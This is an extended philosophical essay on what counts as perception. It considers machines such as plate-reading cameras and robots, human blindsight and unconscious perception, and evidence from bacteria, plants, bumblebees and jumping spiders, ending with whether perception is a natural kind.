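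Searle seems right about the voltages, but perceiving a car involves more than voltages that stand for numerals. Suppose the camera opens a gate for residents' cars. Light from the plate changes the charge on the chip, which eventually starts the motor that lifts the barrier. This would still happen if everyone who could read a number plate disappeared. The convention settles how we describe the steps in between, but the causal connection from the car to the gate doesn't depend on anyone's description.

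In reply, Dretske granted that following rules isn't enough and asked what else a machine needs. He compared explaining the mind to writing a recipe, and wrote that a recipe for thought cannot list somebody else's interpretation as an ingredient, any more than a recipe for candy can list candy. He thought the basic ingredient was easy to find, because even a compass from a hardware shop has some meaning of its own. Its needle indicates north whether or not anybody takes it as a sign. But a compass next to a magnet indicates the magnet, and it is wrong only by the standards of a hiker who wants to go north. To explain how a state could be wrong in its own right, Dretske also needed functions, which leads back to learning.

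Searle would not accept this as a source of real meaning, because he thinks meaning is closely connected with consciousness. If that is his reason, whether a machine's states are about anything depends on whether the machine is conscious, and the argument about voltages adds little.

### A theory that lets machines in

Dilworth's own theory does without functions, information and computation. It starts with what the senses did for animals. Without them, an animal's first dealings with a predator would be the predator's teeth. Eyes and ears let an animal interact with the predator from a distance, for example by running away. Sometimes the response has to wait, as when a lion sees a zebra on the horizon and will try to eat it once it gets close enough. In the meantime, the lion has a disposition toward the zebra, a readiness to do something to it in the right circumstances. Dilworth proposes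 that

*Z* perceives *X* just in case *X* causes a sense organ of *Z* to cause *Z* to acquire a disposition toward *X*.

A surveillance camera that only records traffic does not perceive the cars, because it acquires no disposition toward them. Someone who watches the tape may perceive them with its help. But if the system also reads the plates, finds the address of a speeding car's owner and posts a fine, then according to Dilworth it has perceived the speeding car. His other examples include a gallery that traps intruders behind steel shutters, and a car that drives itself to a garage and refills its oil when the level is low. If the garage's equipment instead reads the car's oil sensor and tops up the oil, the garage is the perceiver.

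The theory gives a neat answer to the old problem of which link in a causal chain a system perceives. Suppose an intruder makes a noise that moves the membrane of a microphone. The microphone's signal correlates with the intruder, the sound and the movement of the membrane. Dilworth says that which of these the system perceives depends on its response. If the signal closes the shutters, the system perceives the intruder. If the signal drives a loudspeaker that cancels out the noise, the system perceives only the sound, even though its microphone works in the same way.

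The fines fit Dilworth's definition less well than they seem to, because it requires a single thing that both affects the sensor and is the target of the disposition. The car causes the image on the chip, but the letter goes to the owner, who may have lent the car to a friend. The gallery fits better, because the intruder who makes the noise is also the one behind the shutters.

The theory may admit too much. Dilworth accepts that a furnace with a thermostat perceives the temperature of the room. By the same reasoning, a mousetrap perceives mice, since a mouse on the trigger plate causes the trap to do something to that very mouse. Yet these devices seem only to register a stimulus and respond to it. Dilworth would say that we hesitate to call them perceivers because they lack other things that human perceivers have, such as beliefs and the ability to deliberate. But people who disagree about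 whether the number-plate camera perceives agree that it lacks beliefs. They want to know whether anything in the camera represents the car, and they can't learn that from the theory.

The theory also has trouble with mistakes. Dilworth describes a gallery system that has become so sensitive that the buzzing of a fly closes the shutters. He says that it misperceives the fly as an intruder. But the fly caused the response and is now behind the shutters, so by the theory's definition the system has perceived a fly. We call this a mistake because the owners installed the shutters to catch thieves. His example of a furnace that should come on at 70 degrees but waits until 65 raises the same problem. In both cases, the standard of correctness comes from the device's purpose, which the theory was meant to do without.

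Requiring a perceiver to interact with what it perceives may also exclude too much. A person who looks at a distant star perceives it, but nothing she does will ever affect it. We could say that she would interact with the star if she were close enough, but then it is hard to see what the requirement would rule out. Similarly, when a vision-language model describes a photograph of a dog, its description goes to the user and does nothing to the dog. It would be surprising if this alone meant that a mousetrap perceives and the model does not.

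Dilworth suggests, as a compromise, that there might be two kinds of perception, a simple kind that furnaces share with earthworms and a sophisticated kind in which a perceiver takes in information and then decides what to do. He argues only that machines have the simple kind. This position is reasonable, but what he calls simple perception looks very much like what others call sensory registration, which they already agreed machines have.

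### Having a body to move

Some theorists make action part of perceiving in a more demanding way. In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing is a skill. A person who holds a bottle with her eyes closed touches only parts of it, yet she feels a whole bottle because she knows how the sensations would change if she moved her hand. O'Regan and Noë think seeing works the same way, and that the perceiver has mastered what they call sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensory stimulation changes as she moves.

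We can write down some of these rules for a camera. If it moves sideways by a distance *b* while facing the same way, the image of an object at distance *D* shifts across the chip by

*f* × *b* / *D*.

If a camera with a 50 mm lens moves 10 cm sideways, a bollard 1 m away shifts by 5 mm in the image, and a wall 10 m away shifts by only 0.5 mm. If the camera instead turns one degree on the spot, anything in the middle of the image shifts by about 0.9 mm, whatever its distance.

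A delivery robot could learn both rules by predicting what its camera will show after each movement and comparing the prediction with the actual image. A software agent that can turn and zoom a camera on a fixed post could learn how turning and zooming change the picture. But it could not use its own movements to tell near things from far ones, because turning on the spot doesn't shift them relative to each other in the picture. A vision-language model that receives photographs from its users controls no movements, so it cannot practise the skill at all.

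The robot's ability to predict its images may be the kind of mastery O'Regan and Noë have in mind. Dilworth notes that a furnace obviously has no practical knowledge of how its own actions affect what it senses, but a robot that predicts the results of its movements is harder to dismiss. A fruit fly subtracts the motion due to its own turning from the motion it senses, and if this counts as mastery, the robot's predictions should count too. If mastery means a practical understanding that flies lack, the robot probably lacks it too, but so do many animals that most people would say can see.

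The theory does not require a perceiver to be currently able to move. A paralysed person can still see, because she keeps the skill even if she cannot use it. Dilworth makes a similar point about dispositions: salt is soluble even on a planet without water. This reasoning covers a robot with jammed wheels, but not a system that never had anything to move.

The psychologist James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology, also connected perception with movement, but he thought that most of the work was done by the light. As we move around, the pattern of light at the eye changes in lawful ways, and some features of the changing pattern directly specify what we need to know. The psychologist David Lee worked out a famous example. If *h* is the size of an object's image and *h*′ the speed at which it grows, then for an approach at constant speed

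time until contact = *h* / *h*′.

Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s toward a person 1.8 m tall who is 10 m away. With a 50 mm lens, her image is 9 mm high and grows by 1.8 mm per second, so the robot will reach her in 9 / 1.8 = 5 seconds. It can calculate this, and brake in time, without knowing her height, her distance or its own speed. Burge's cameras, by contrast, had to reconstruct height and distance from an ambiguous image.

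A robot can clearly use this kind of information. Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances, which are what the environment offers them for good or ill. A step affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. Whether a kerb affords crossing to a robot depends on the robot's wheels, so its body does give it affordances of a sort. The camera on the post has very few, since it can only look somewhere else. But "for good or ill" is harder to apply to either of them. A collision is bad for the company that has to repair the robot, but not obviously bad for the robot.

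### Having something at stake

In enactive theories, this difference is fundamental, because a living thing brings about its own world of experience by acting to keep itself alive. Cummins, in *Phenomenal Worlds and Nervous System Activity*, starts from a single cell of *E. coli*, which alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling at random. It tumbles less when it senses more food, so on average it moves toward the food. Its movement exposes it to differences in food concentration, which in turn affect how it moves. Cummins treats the cell's perception and action as a single relation between the cell and its surroundings.

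The cell's world contains one distinction, between the direction with more food and the others. Other chemicals may vary around it, but those that don't affect its survival are not part of its world, like the television signals that pass through our living rooms. Cummins thinks that in principle the same is true of other organisms, up to humans. The larva of the box jellyfish has no nervous system, but some of its cells contain both a light-sensitive part and a hair that steers the animal. A nervous system allows an animal to respond with a part of its body far from where the signal arrives, and to combine signals from several places. Cummins doubts that it also needs to represent the world. A hummingbird's beak fits a certain flower because the two evolved together, and we don't say that the beak represents the flower.

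An engineer could easily build a light-sensitive rudder like the jellyfish larva's. A robot that drives to its charger when the battery runs low does something toward keeping itself going. But it can stand for a year with a flat battery and still work afterwards, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart. No delivery robot builds or repairs its own body from materials it finds. Enactive theories therefore seem to rule out perception in today's robots, though perhaps not in an artificial organism that sustained itself.

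Cummins appeals to evolution to explain why creatures can distinguish some things and not others, since an organism has no reason to keep a useless sensitivity. But training can explain the same thing in a robot that learned to rely on the signal for people and ignore the time of day. To exclude the robot, an enactive theorist has to add that perception must serve the perceiver's own survival. Springle similarly requires percepts to serve the perceiver's needs, but doesn't mention metabolism.

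If a perceiver must be alive, bacteria are better candidates than any robot. Burge and Matthen would consider the robot the better candidate, because they look for constancy or a sense of what is distinct from oneself. The two sides may be talking about different things. Cummins defines the cell's phenomenal world as "the totality of immediate experience", and perception might not depend on being alive even if experience does.

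### Perceiving without consciousness

Whether perception requires experience is easier to investigate in people, since experimenters can ask them what they see. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips and Block (2016) disagree about whether humans ever perceive something without being conscious of it. Both use Burge's account, on which a perceptual state must represent something objectively and belong to the individual. Block thinks seeing is a single natural kind with conscious and unconscious varieties, but Phillips thinks the experiments have not shown that the unconscious variety exists.

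One source of evidence on whether a perceiver must be conscious is blindsight, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people apparently blind in part of their visual field. *Do we have Unconscious Perception?* (Stanbury, 2020) describes a patient known as DB. Researchers showed him a striped circle in his blind area and asked him to guess whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. DB said he could see nothing, but he guessed right 90 to 95% of the time. The paper goes on to defend the idea that a self-driving car could perceive.

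Phillips suspects that some of these patients see something faintly but are cautious about saying so. Signal detection theory shows how large the effect of caution can be. Suppose that activity in someone's visual system averages 0 when there is no light and 1.5 when there is a faint one, and varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. If she says "yes" only when the activity exceeds 2, she will report the light in 31% of the trials in which it appears. If we instead ask her which of two intervals contained the light, she can pick the one with more activity and will be right about 86% of the time, even though her visual system is equally sensitive in both tasks.

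Phillips adds that blindsight may not involve constancy. In one experiment, DB matched coloured stimuli by the wavelength of the light rather than the colour of the surface, so his remaining vision may register only the proximal stimulus.

Block prefers evidence from people with undamaged brains. In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a bright patchwork that changes ten times a second, and the other sees an ordinary picture. People usually report only the patchwork, sometimes for minutes. In a 2006 experiment by Yi Jiang and colleagues, the hidden picture showed a nude man or woman on one side and a scrambled version on the other. A faint striped patch then appeared briefly on one side, and participants had to say which way it tilted. People judge tilt better where they are already attending, so their accuracy showed where their attention had gone. The experimenters discarded the data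 of anyone who noticed a difference between the two sides.

The hidden nudes attracted or repelled participants' attention depending on their sexual preferences. For instance, pictures of naked men usually repelled the attention of heterosexual men. Block concludes that the participants perceived the nudes unconsciously. Because the effect followed their personal preferences, he attributes the perception to them as individuals and not just to their visual systems.

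Phillips objects that whether a state belongs to the individual depends on its role, above all on whether she can use it in deciding what to do, and not just on whether its content matters to her. He points out that attention can shift by reflex, and that the size of people's pupils also varies with their sexual preferences, though we would not call a widening pupil something a person does. Block answers that even the pupil's response isn't a simple reflex, because it depends on attention, context and imagination. He knows of no evidence for a reflex that directs attention to features like these. He also denies that a state belongs to the individual only if it is available for her decisions, and says that Burge described this only as the typical case.

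The experiment does not settle the matter, because nobody can switch a participant's preferences on and off between trials to see whether those preferences are directing attention. In another study, people had to name the colour of a shape. Just before it appeared, the experimenters showed them another coloured shape, under different lighting, which they could not detect. People responded about 25 milliseconds faster when the two shapes had the same surface colour than when they merely reflected the same light. Phillips concedes that this is arguably good evidence of unconscious colour constancy, and denies only that the state belonged to the person, since it may have stayed within her visual system.

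The philosopher Henry Taylor thinks there may be no fact of the matter in disputed cases like these. Peters, Kentridge and colleagues, whose discussion *Does unconscious perception really exist?* included both Phillips and Block, trace much of the dispute to disagreement about what its terms mean. Some of Phillips's critics hold that psychology and common sense both accept unconscious perception by default, so the burden of proof is on him. In *Unconscious perception reconsidered*, Phillips (2018) rejects the idea that unconscious perception is "simply an empirical given".

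### What follows for a machine that isn't conscious

If Block is right, a machine's lack of consciousness does not by itself rule out perception. But his argument from the hidden nudes relies on the participants' own values and understanding, which a robot may lack. He also would not accept a colour-constancy mechanism inside a camera as sufficient for perception unless its results belonged to the machine as a whole.

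If Phillips is right that unconscious perception has yet to be shown, it doesn't follow that perception must be conscious. If it must be, a machine without consciousness perceives nothing. Phillips objects to the human experiments on the grounds that the hidden state may be unavailable to the person. Experimenters who hide a picture from consciousness may also cut it off from deliberate action, so they cannot easily tell which of the two losses matters. This objection doesn't apply to every machine. In some robots, an estimate of where a pedestrian is standing can affect steering, route planning and what the robot says. A robot that used its visual states throughout its decision-making without being conscious would show that a state can be available in this way without being conscious. Some theories of consciousness would deny that such a robot is possible, because they identify being conscious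 with this kind of availability.

*Does perceiving require perceptual experience?* reports that Block now draws his evidence from the control of everyday reaching and grasping, which is closer to robotics. Stanbury describes a patient called DF, whose vision was damaged by carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not say what angle a slot was at, and her guesses were no better than chance, but she turned her hand correctly when asked to post a letter through it. If DF perceives the slot's angle without being conscious of it, lack of experience becomes a weaker reason to deny that a robot arm doing the same thing perceives the angle. But Phillips could reply that DF's visual system only controls her hand, in which case the robot arm might also be doing no more than controlling its movement.

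Naive realists, who take the relational view of perception, seem to have the simplest reason to exclude machines, because they usually explain what seeing is like by the perceiver's relation to the object. Block argues that unconscious seeing would be a serious problem for them, because if seeing can occur without awareness, it must consist in representing, and then conscious seeing probably does too.

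Phillips replies that a naive realist could deny that conscious and unconscious seeing are the same kind of thing. A machine without consciousness could then have at most the unconscious kind. Alternatively, the naive realist could hold that the same relation sometimes occurs without consciousness. Phillips compares this to friendship, which helps to make a good life good but can also exist in a bad one. On this second view, a robot could see a table without experiencing it and without representing it either accurately or inaccurately. The naive realist would then have to explain what relation the robot has to the table that a mirror facing the table does not.

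## Which living things perceive, and how is that established?

A bacterium, a pea plant, a bumblebee and a jumping spider all respond to their surroundings, but none of them can report what it senses. To find out whether such an organism perceives, biologists look for the simplest mechanism that would produce its behaviour, then test whether the organism does anything that this mechanism can't explain.

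The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave this practice its best-known rule in 1894. According to Morgan's canon, we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would also explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched him learn. Tony first lifted the latch by accident while poking his head through the railings, and needed many more attempts before he went straight to the right gap. Trial and error was enough to explain the trick, so Morgan did not need to suppose that Tony understood latches, as a visitor might have.

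### Bacteria

*E. coli* reaches food by tumbling less often when it senses more of it. The cell is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the concentration of food is nearly the same at its front and its back. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland investigated how bacteria still find their way up a gradient by quickly mixing *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a stronger solution of a nutrient. The new solution was the same everywhere, yet the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as they normally do on their way up a gradient. They must have been comparing the concentration with what it had been a moment earlier.

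Later experiments suggested that *E. coli* makes roughly this comparison:

signal = average over the last second − average over the three seconds before that

Suppose the concentration rises by one unit per second as the cell swims. The first average equals the concentration half a second ago, and the second equals the concentration two and a half seconds ago. The signal is 2 units, so the cell keeps going. In a uniform solution of any strength, the signal is zero.

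The cell's memory is chemical. Food that binds to its receptors suppresses tumbling at once, and a slower reaction then returns the receptors to their usual activity. Because this reaction lags behind, the cell's chemical state still reflects recent concentrations. This explains how bacteria gather around food without representing where it is.

Over a wide range of concentrations, the cell responds to proportional changes, so a 10% rise has about the same effect in a weak solution as in a strong one. It doesn't reconstruct any distal object to do this, and neither does a device that responds only to the ratio of two luminances.

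### Plants

If a potted plant lies on its side, its stem bends upward as it grows. In Matthen's description, certain cells contain small bodies that sink when the plant tilts. The cells send a signal that makes the lower side of the stem grow faster, and a further process straightens the stem above the bend. The response depends on where these bodies lie inside the plant, so we can explain it without supposing that the plant represents gravity as a force outside itself.

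The Venus flytrap looks like a hunter because its trap snaps shut when an insect touches the trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds. Matthen suggests that the first touch puts the trap into a brief alert state, and that a second touch closes it only during that state. A mechanism like this responds to the timing of touches without representing time, the insect or the insect's location.

Roots even make detours. When a root growing toward richer soil meets a rock, every way around may lead through poorer soil at first, so a root that only grew toward more nutrients would get stuck. Matthen gives two possible explanations. The root may follow a different gradient, such as moisture or the pressure of the rock. Or it may get past by chance, because growing roots constantly circle a little, as Charles Darwin documented, and this can carry the tip to a point from which the soil gets richer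 again. Neither explanation involves a map, so a detour alone is poor evidence that an organism represents where it is going.

Plants may also learn. *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when disturbed. In 2014, Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance, without harming them, and the plants gradually stopped folding their leaves. Psychologists call this kind of decline habituation and count it among the simplest forms of learning. The leaves folded again when the experimenters shook the plants, which rules out complete exhaustion, although tired leaves might still respond to a stronger stimulus.

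The philosopher Michael Tye has denied that plants have conscious experiences, and he mentions their supposed inability to learn. Matthen thinks the botanical evidence contradicts Tye's picture of plants. He still denies that plants perceive, because a plant can get used to falling without sensing anything as distinct from itself.

### Do plants predict what is out there?

Calvo and Friston (2017), in *Predicting green*, credit plants with much more. They start from Friston's free-energy principle, a theory on which living things keep themselves in the states that are probable for them. The surprise of a state with probability *p* is

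surprise = −ln *p*.

For instance, if a plant has a 1% probability of being in very salty soil, being there has a surprise of about 4.6, while being anywhere else has a surprise of 0.01. Calvo and Friston propose that plants predict the signals they will receive and reduce any mismatch in one of two ways. A plant in salty soil can update its prediction and adjust its chemistry to the salt, or it can turn its roots away until the incoming signals match the original prediction. Calvo and Friston conclude that plant perception involves "predictive hypotheses as to what is out there", such as a herbivore or a stream of water.

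Part of their evidence comes from peas, which grow more roots where nutrients are increasing than where they are constant, even if the constant patch is richer. Suppose one patch has risen from 1 unit of nutrients to 3, while another has stayed at 4. A plant that responded only to the current level would grow more roots in the second patch. Growing more in the first makes sense if it will soon be the richer of the two.

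A root could favour the rising patch without any internal state that concerns the future, by responding to the difference between present and recent levels, as bacteria do. Natural selection could have produced roots that do this because rising levels often keep rising. Matthen cites a 2023 study in which wheat shoots responded to differences between stimuli over different timescales, yet he also says there is no evidence that plants make comparisons over measured time. His argument doesn't need this claim, since *E. coli* makes such comparisons without a map.

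Matthen replies that Calvo and Friston have shown, at most, that a plant can respond in a way that suits water it will soon meet. It doesn't follow that the plant locates the water in space or senses it as something other than itself. This seems right, though Calvo and Friston could reject his definition of perception. They don't even insist that a plant's predictive model represents anything.

A more serious problem is that their theory covers too much. They write that, technically, it makes no distinction between a brain, a plant, a cell and an organelle (a working part inside a cell). If all of these minimise surprise, we can't conclude from a plant doing so that it perceives in any sense in which bacteria don't.

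In *“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior*, Calvo, Baluška and Sims (2016) had earlier proposed a way to test the claim about prediction by comparing two rival hypotheses. A feature detector responds when a certain stimulus is present, whereas a predictive system responds when the stimulus differs from what it predicted. Feature detection alone would have trouble explaining a plant that reacted when a regular stimulus failed to arrive. Even then, Matthen could grant that the plant predicts its own signals but deny that it perceives their causes.

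### Bumblebees

Bumblebees can recognise by touch a shape they have previously only seen, which is harder to explain by the state of a single sensor. In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020) trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by pairing one shape with sugar water and the other with bitter quinine. The bees learned in the light, where they could see the shapes but not touch them because, as Scientific American reports, the shapes were inside closed petri dishes. The experimenters then tested the bees in the dark, where they could touch the shapes but not see them. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, the bees spent more time exploring the shape that had come with sugar. They also succeeded when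 they learned by touch in the dark and then had to choose by sight.

Solvi and colleagues conclude that bumblebees have internal representations of shape that don't depend on a particular sense. A bee that had stored only the pattern of light from a cube could not have recognized the cube in the dark.

The representation may be quite sparse, though. A cube has corners and a sphere does not, so the bees might have remembered only "corners" and not the whole shape. Researchers can test this by checking whether the training transfers to new shapes, which the bees cannot have memorised. If bees trained to prefer cubes over spheres also preferred pyramids, but lost interest in cubes with rounded corners, they would probably be relying on corners.

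How an animal explores a stimulus can also help to show what it has learned. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees that had learned a pattern of scented holes then favoured the same pattern when they could only see it. They might have learned the pattern by tracing all of it as they moved. The experimenters therefore examined the bees' movements during training, since a bee that visited only part of the pattern could not have learned the whole pattern this way.

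In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight on first seeing them. Solvi's experiment doesn't answer this question for bees. Her bees had been able to see before the experiment, so they may already have learned how things that feel a certain way tend to look.

Matthen counts bees as perceivers for a different reason: they pick up food and carry it home, so they must handle it as something separate from their own bodies. Whether they also have a map is more controversial. Honeybees perform a dance that indicates the direction and distance of food. Suppose a dance indicates food 300 m east of the hive, and an experimenter catches a bee as she leaves and releases her 200 m north of the hive. If the bee treats the dance only as a flying instruction, she will end up 200 m north of the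 food. A 2023 study tracked displaced bees by radar and found that they first flew roughly as the dance indicated, but then tended to search toward the food's real location. Matthen finds this compelling evidence of a map.

### Jumping spiders

Jumping spiders can recognise motionless mates, rivals and predators from up to 30 body lengths away, according to Tarsitano and Jackson. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders and often approach them by a roundabout route. *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) tested whether 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders could plan such a route in advance.

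Each spider started on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and the tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. A separate walkway led from the platform to each box. After leaving the tower, the spider could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

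*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports 251 correct choices and 15 incorrect ones in the experiment. If the 266 spiders had chosen at random, we would expect 133 correct choices, with a standard deviation of √266 / 2, or about 8. The actual number is more than 14 standard deviations higher, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

An animal may instead be responding to a simple cue. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged for the questioner not to know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. He had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. In the spider experiment, the lures were made from dead spiders, so they gave no sign of life. The other box held pieces of leaf, so the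 spiders could not just head for whichever box had something in it. The experimenters removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the tower. They also tested each spider only once and without training, which rules out the kind of learning that explained Tony's trick with the gate.

In a follow-up, Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, gave spiders of one species a single winding walkway. In some trials there was also a causeway that led straight across the water. The ethanol in which the experimenters preserved the dead prey had probably removed any smell, and they cleaned the apparatus after every trial to reduce chemical traces from earlier spiders. The spiders made these choices:

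| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Winding walkway | Edge facing the box | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | absent | 38 | 22 | 12 |
| Prey | present | 11 | 49 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | absent | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Leaf pieces | present | 0 | 15 | 9 |

The spiders used the winding walkway only if they had seen prey, and mostly when there was no direct way across. In the first row, 22 spiders went to the edge facing the prey, although only water lay beyond it, which suggests that the prey's direction attracts a spider even when it cannot go that way. The experimenters excluded spiders that looked at the scene too briefly or wandered after leaving the tower, so the figures for prey cover only spiders that made a fairly direct choice.

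*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes spiders in the 2016 experiment as intent on the start of the correct path while they climbed down. They may have picked out that spot from the tower and remembered it, but forgotten where the prey was. Picking out the spot wouldn't necessarily take much insight. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) found that spiders looked over both routes and, when one had a gap, chose the complete one. A spider could do this by moving its gaze back from the prey along each walkway and heading for the start of whichever one its gaze could follow all the way.

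This explanation is simpler than one in which the spider has a detailed mental map, but it involves much more than the explanation of a root's detour. The spider has to pick out a place at a distance, keep track of it while climbing down, and go there without a gradient to follow. This is good evidence of perception in Matthen's sense. The experiment is less informative about whether the spider perceives in Burge's sense, because it doesn't directly test for constancy.

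We can learn more about what these spiders see from a different kind of mistake. *Evarcha culicivora*, a jumping spider that hunts mosquitoes, responds to stick figures of its prey. *Study Replication* reports that it seems to go by how the legs and abdomen are oriented relative to each other. A stick figure lacks most of the detail of a real mosquito, so the spider can't need that detail for recognition. Characteristic errors are useful for studying human vision for the same reason. A grey card looks white when it is the brightest thing in view, which is one reason to think that vision uses the brightest surface as its standard.

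### How far should we trust Morgan's canon?

Morgan's canon protects us from overestimating animals' mental faculties, but not from underestimating them. The philosopher Elliott Sober has questioned why an explanation in terms of lower faculties should be more likely to be true. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has argued that we should drop the canon, accept whichever explanation the evidence supports, and suspend judgement when it supports none. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher faculty if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

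It isn't always clear which explanation is simplest. The primatologist Frans de Waal points out that when closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they share the same mental processes than that each evolved its own. This helps the case for chimpanzees but does little for spiders, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. For spiders, the better argument is that one ability can replace a list of rules. Someone who denies that spiders represent places needs one rule for choosing between walkways, another for gaps and another for causeways. Keeping track of where things are would explain all three results.

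Fitzpatrick's approach seems better for cases like these. It leads to the same conclusion about bacteria as the canon, because comparing concentrations over time explains the evidence so well. But for bees and spiders, it doesn't require us to prefer an untested simple rule over a representation that predicted the results.

Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued that when one species fails a test that another passes, the cause may be a difference in motivation or senses rather than intelligence. Cross and Jackson ran into this problem when, according to National Geographic (2016), other jumping spiders ignored the walkways that *Portia* had used in earlier experiments. If the experimenters had stopped there, they might have concluded that only *Portia* could plan a detour.

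### Comparing animals on several dimensions

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the psychologists Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton argue against ranking animals' consciousness on a single scale. They describe five dimensions of consciousness, one of which is perceptual richness. The other four are how richly an animal experiences things as good or bad, how unified its experience is at a given moment, how its experience is connected over time, and how conscious it is of itself. Each species gets a profile across these dimensions, so two species can differ without either being more conscious overall.

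Birch, Schnell and Clayton assess perceptual richness separately for each sense, since an animal might have a rich sense of smell but poor vision. They also divide richness into bandwidth (how much the animal experiences at once), acuity (how fine a difference it can detect) and the ability to sort what it perceives into categories. A single score for vision would hide such differences in a jumping spider. Its main pair of eyes sees fine detail, but only in a field less than five degrees wide, while its other three pairs cover almost everything around it less sharply.

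The detour experiments alone cannot establish how rich a spider's conscious perception is. The blindsight patient DB could tell which way stripes ran while insisting that he saw nothing, so a spider might tell prey from leaves without being conscious of either. Researchers could get evidence of consciousness by finding a task that people can do only when they are aware of the stimulus, then testing whether spiders can do it too.

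## Is perception a distinct kind or a matter of degree?

Rating a spider's vision on several dimensions can show how it differs from a bee's, but it doesn't tell us whether bacteria perceive very poorly or don't perceive at all, in which case there is nothing to rate. Burge holds that they don't perceive, because he thinks perception is a natural kind and bacteria fall outside it.

A natural kind is a grouping that exists independently of our classifications and supports scientific inference. Many philosophers regard the chemical elements as the best examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). Every gold atom has 79 protons, so a chemist who finds the melting point of one pure sample can predict that of the next. Weeds, by contrast, are plants that gardeners don't want, so if we learn that one weed is poisonous, we can infer almost nothing about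 the others.

### Burge's case for a kind

Burge grants that there is an anatomical and physiological continuum between an amoeba's sensitivity to light and human vision. But he thinks psychologists' explanations of vision in mammals and other complex animals pick out a distinctive kind of state. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls the boundary a "cut in nature" and denies that it is merely useful for some theory.

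The two claims are compatible because a grouping can matter in one science and not in another. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) makes this point about the shapes by which we recognise faces. These include partly hidden faces, disfigured faces and rough sketches, and a category containing all of them is not useful in geometry. Burge compares the category to the North Sea, which doesn't appear in the theories of physics but matters to shipping routes and territorial claims. He thinks this is enough to make it objective.

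Burge adds that a state which merely registers a stimulus can even have the function of correlating with it. On this view, making a thermostat more reliable does not bring it closer to perceiving, because it would still lack accuracy conditions.

If perception is a natural kind, finding that an animal perceives should let us predict other things about it. Burge claims that perception, short-term perceptual memory, perceptual anticipation and states that guide action always occur together. His view is testable, at least in principle. For example, if a jumping spider sees a walkway, it should also be able to keep track of the walkway briefly after looking away.

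### Can a gradual history produce a sharp difference?

Evolution works in small steps, so it may seem that no animal could have perceived if its parents did not. But a small change in a cause can make a large difference to its effects. In a nuclear reactor, atoms that split release neutrons, which can split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If a million atoms split at the start, the number that split in round *n* is

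1,000,000 × *k*ⁿ.

If *k* is 0.99, only about 43 atoms split in round 1,000. If *k* is 1.01 and nothing else intervenes, about 21 billion do. Operators can change *k* smoothly by moving a control rod, yet the reaction dies out at 0.99 and sustains itself at 1.01.

Perception might have a threshold like this. Perhaps a nervous system has to combine several signals before any of its states concerns a distal object, and with one signal fewer, none would. The reactor shows only that such a threshold is possible.

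A difference in kind doesn't require a sharp boundary. There is no exact moment at which a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, but a butterfly isn't just a caterpillar with more of something. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether some generations of animals perceived, although bacteria clearly don't perceive and mammals clearly do.

### Taylor's alternative

Henry Taylor (2019) develops a view of this sort in *Fuzziness in the Mind*. He starts from an assumption he finds on both sides of the dispute over unconscious perception. The two sides argue about whether an unconscious state involves constancy and belongs to the individual. This would settle whether the state is perceptual only if being sensory, involving constancy and belonging to the individual are each necessary for perception and together sufficient. Taylor calls this assumption perceptual kind essentialism. He is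 less sure that Burge accepts it, since Burge says that the conditions for belonging to a kind may be necessary, sufficient or both.

Taylor then argues that essentialism fits biological and psychological kinds badly. New kinds emerge over long periods in which some properties disappear and others replace them, so we shouldn't expect every member to have a fixed list of properties. A list also can't distinguish a real kind from a collection of things that share properties by coincidence, and it doesn't explain why the properties go together.

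Taylor says that philosophers of biology almost unanimously reject essentialism. The main exception he mentions is Michael Devitt, who has since defended essentialism at book length in *Biological Essentialism* (2023). Taylor also cites Elliott Sober, but Sober's support is weaker than the citation suggests. In *Evolution, population thinking, and essentialism* (1980), Sober says that the difficulty of drawing a line between species is not fatal to essentialism. He thinks the real conflict with evolutionary theory is that essentialists explain variation as departure from a species' natural state.

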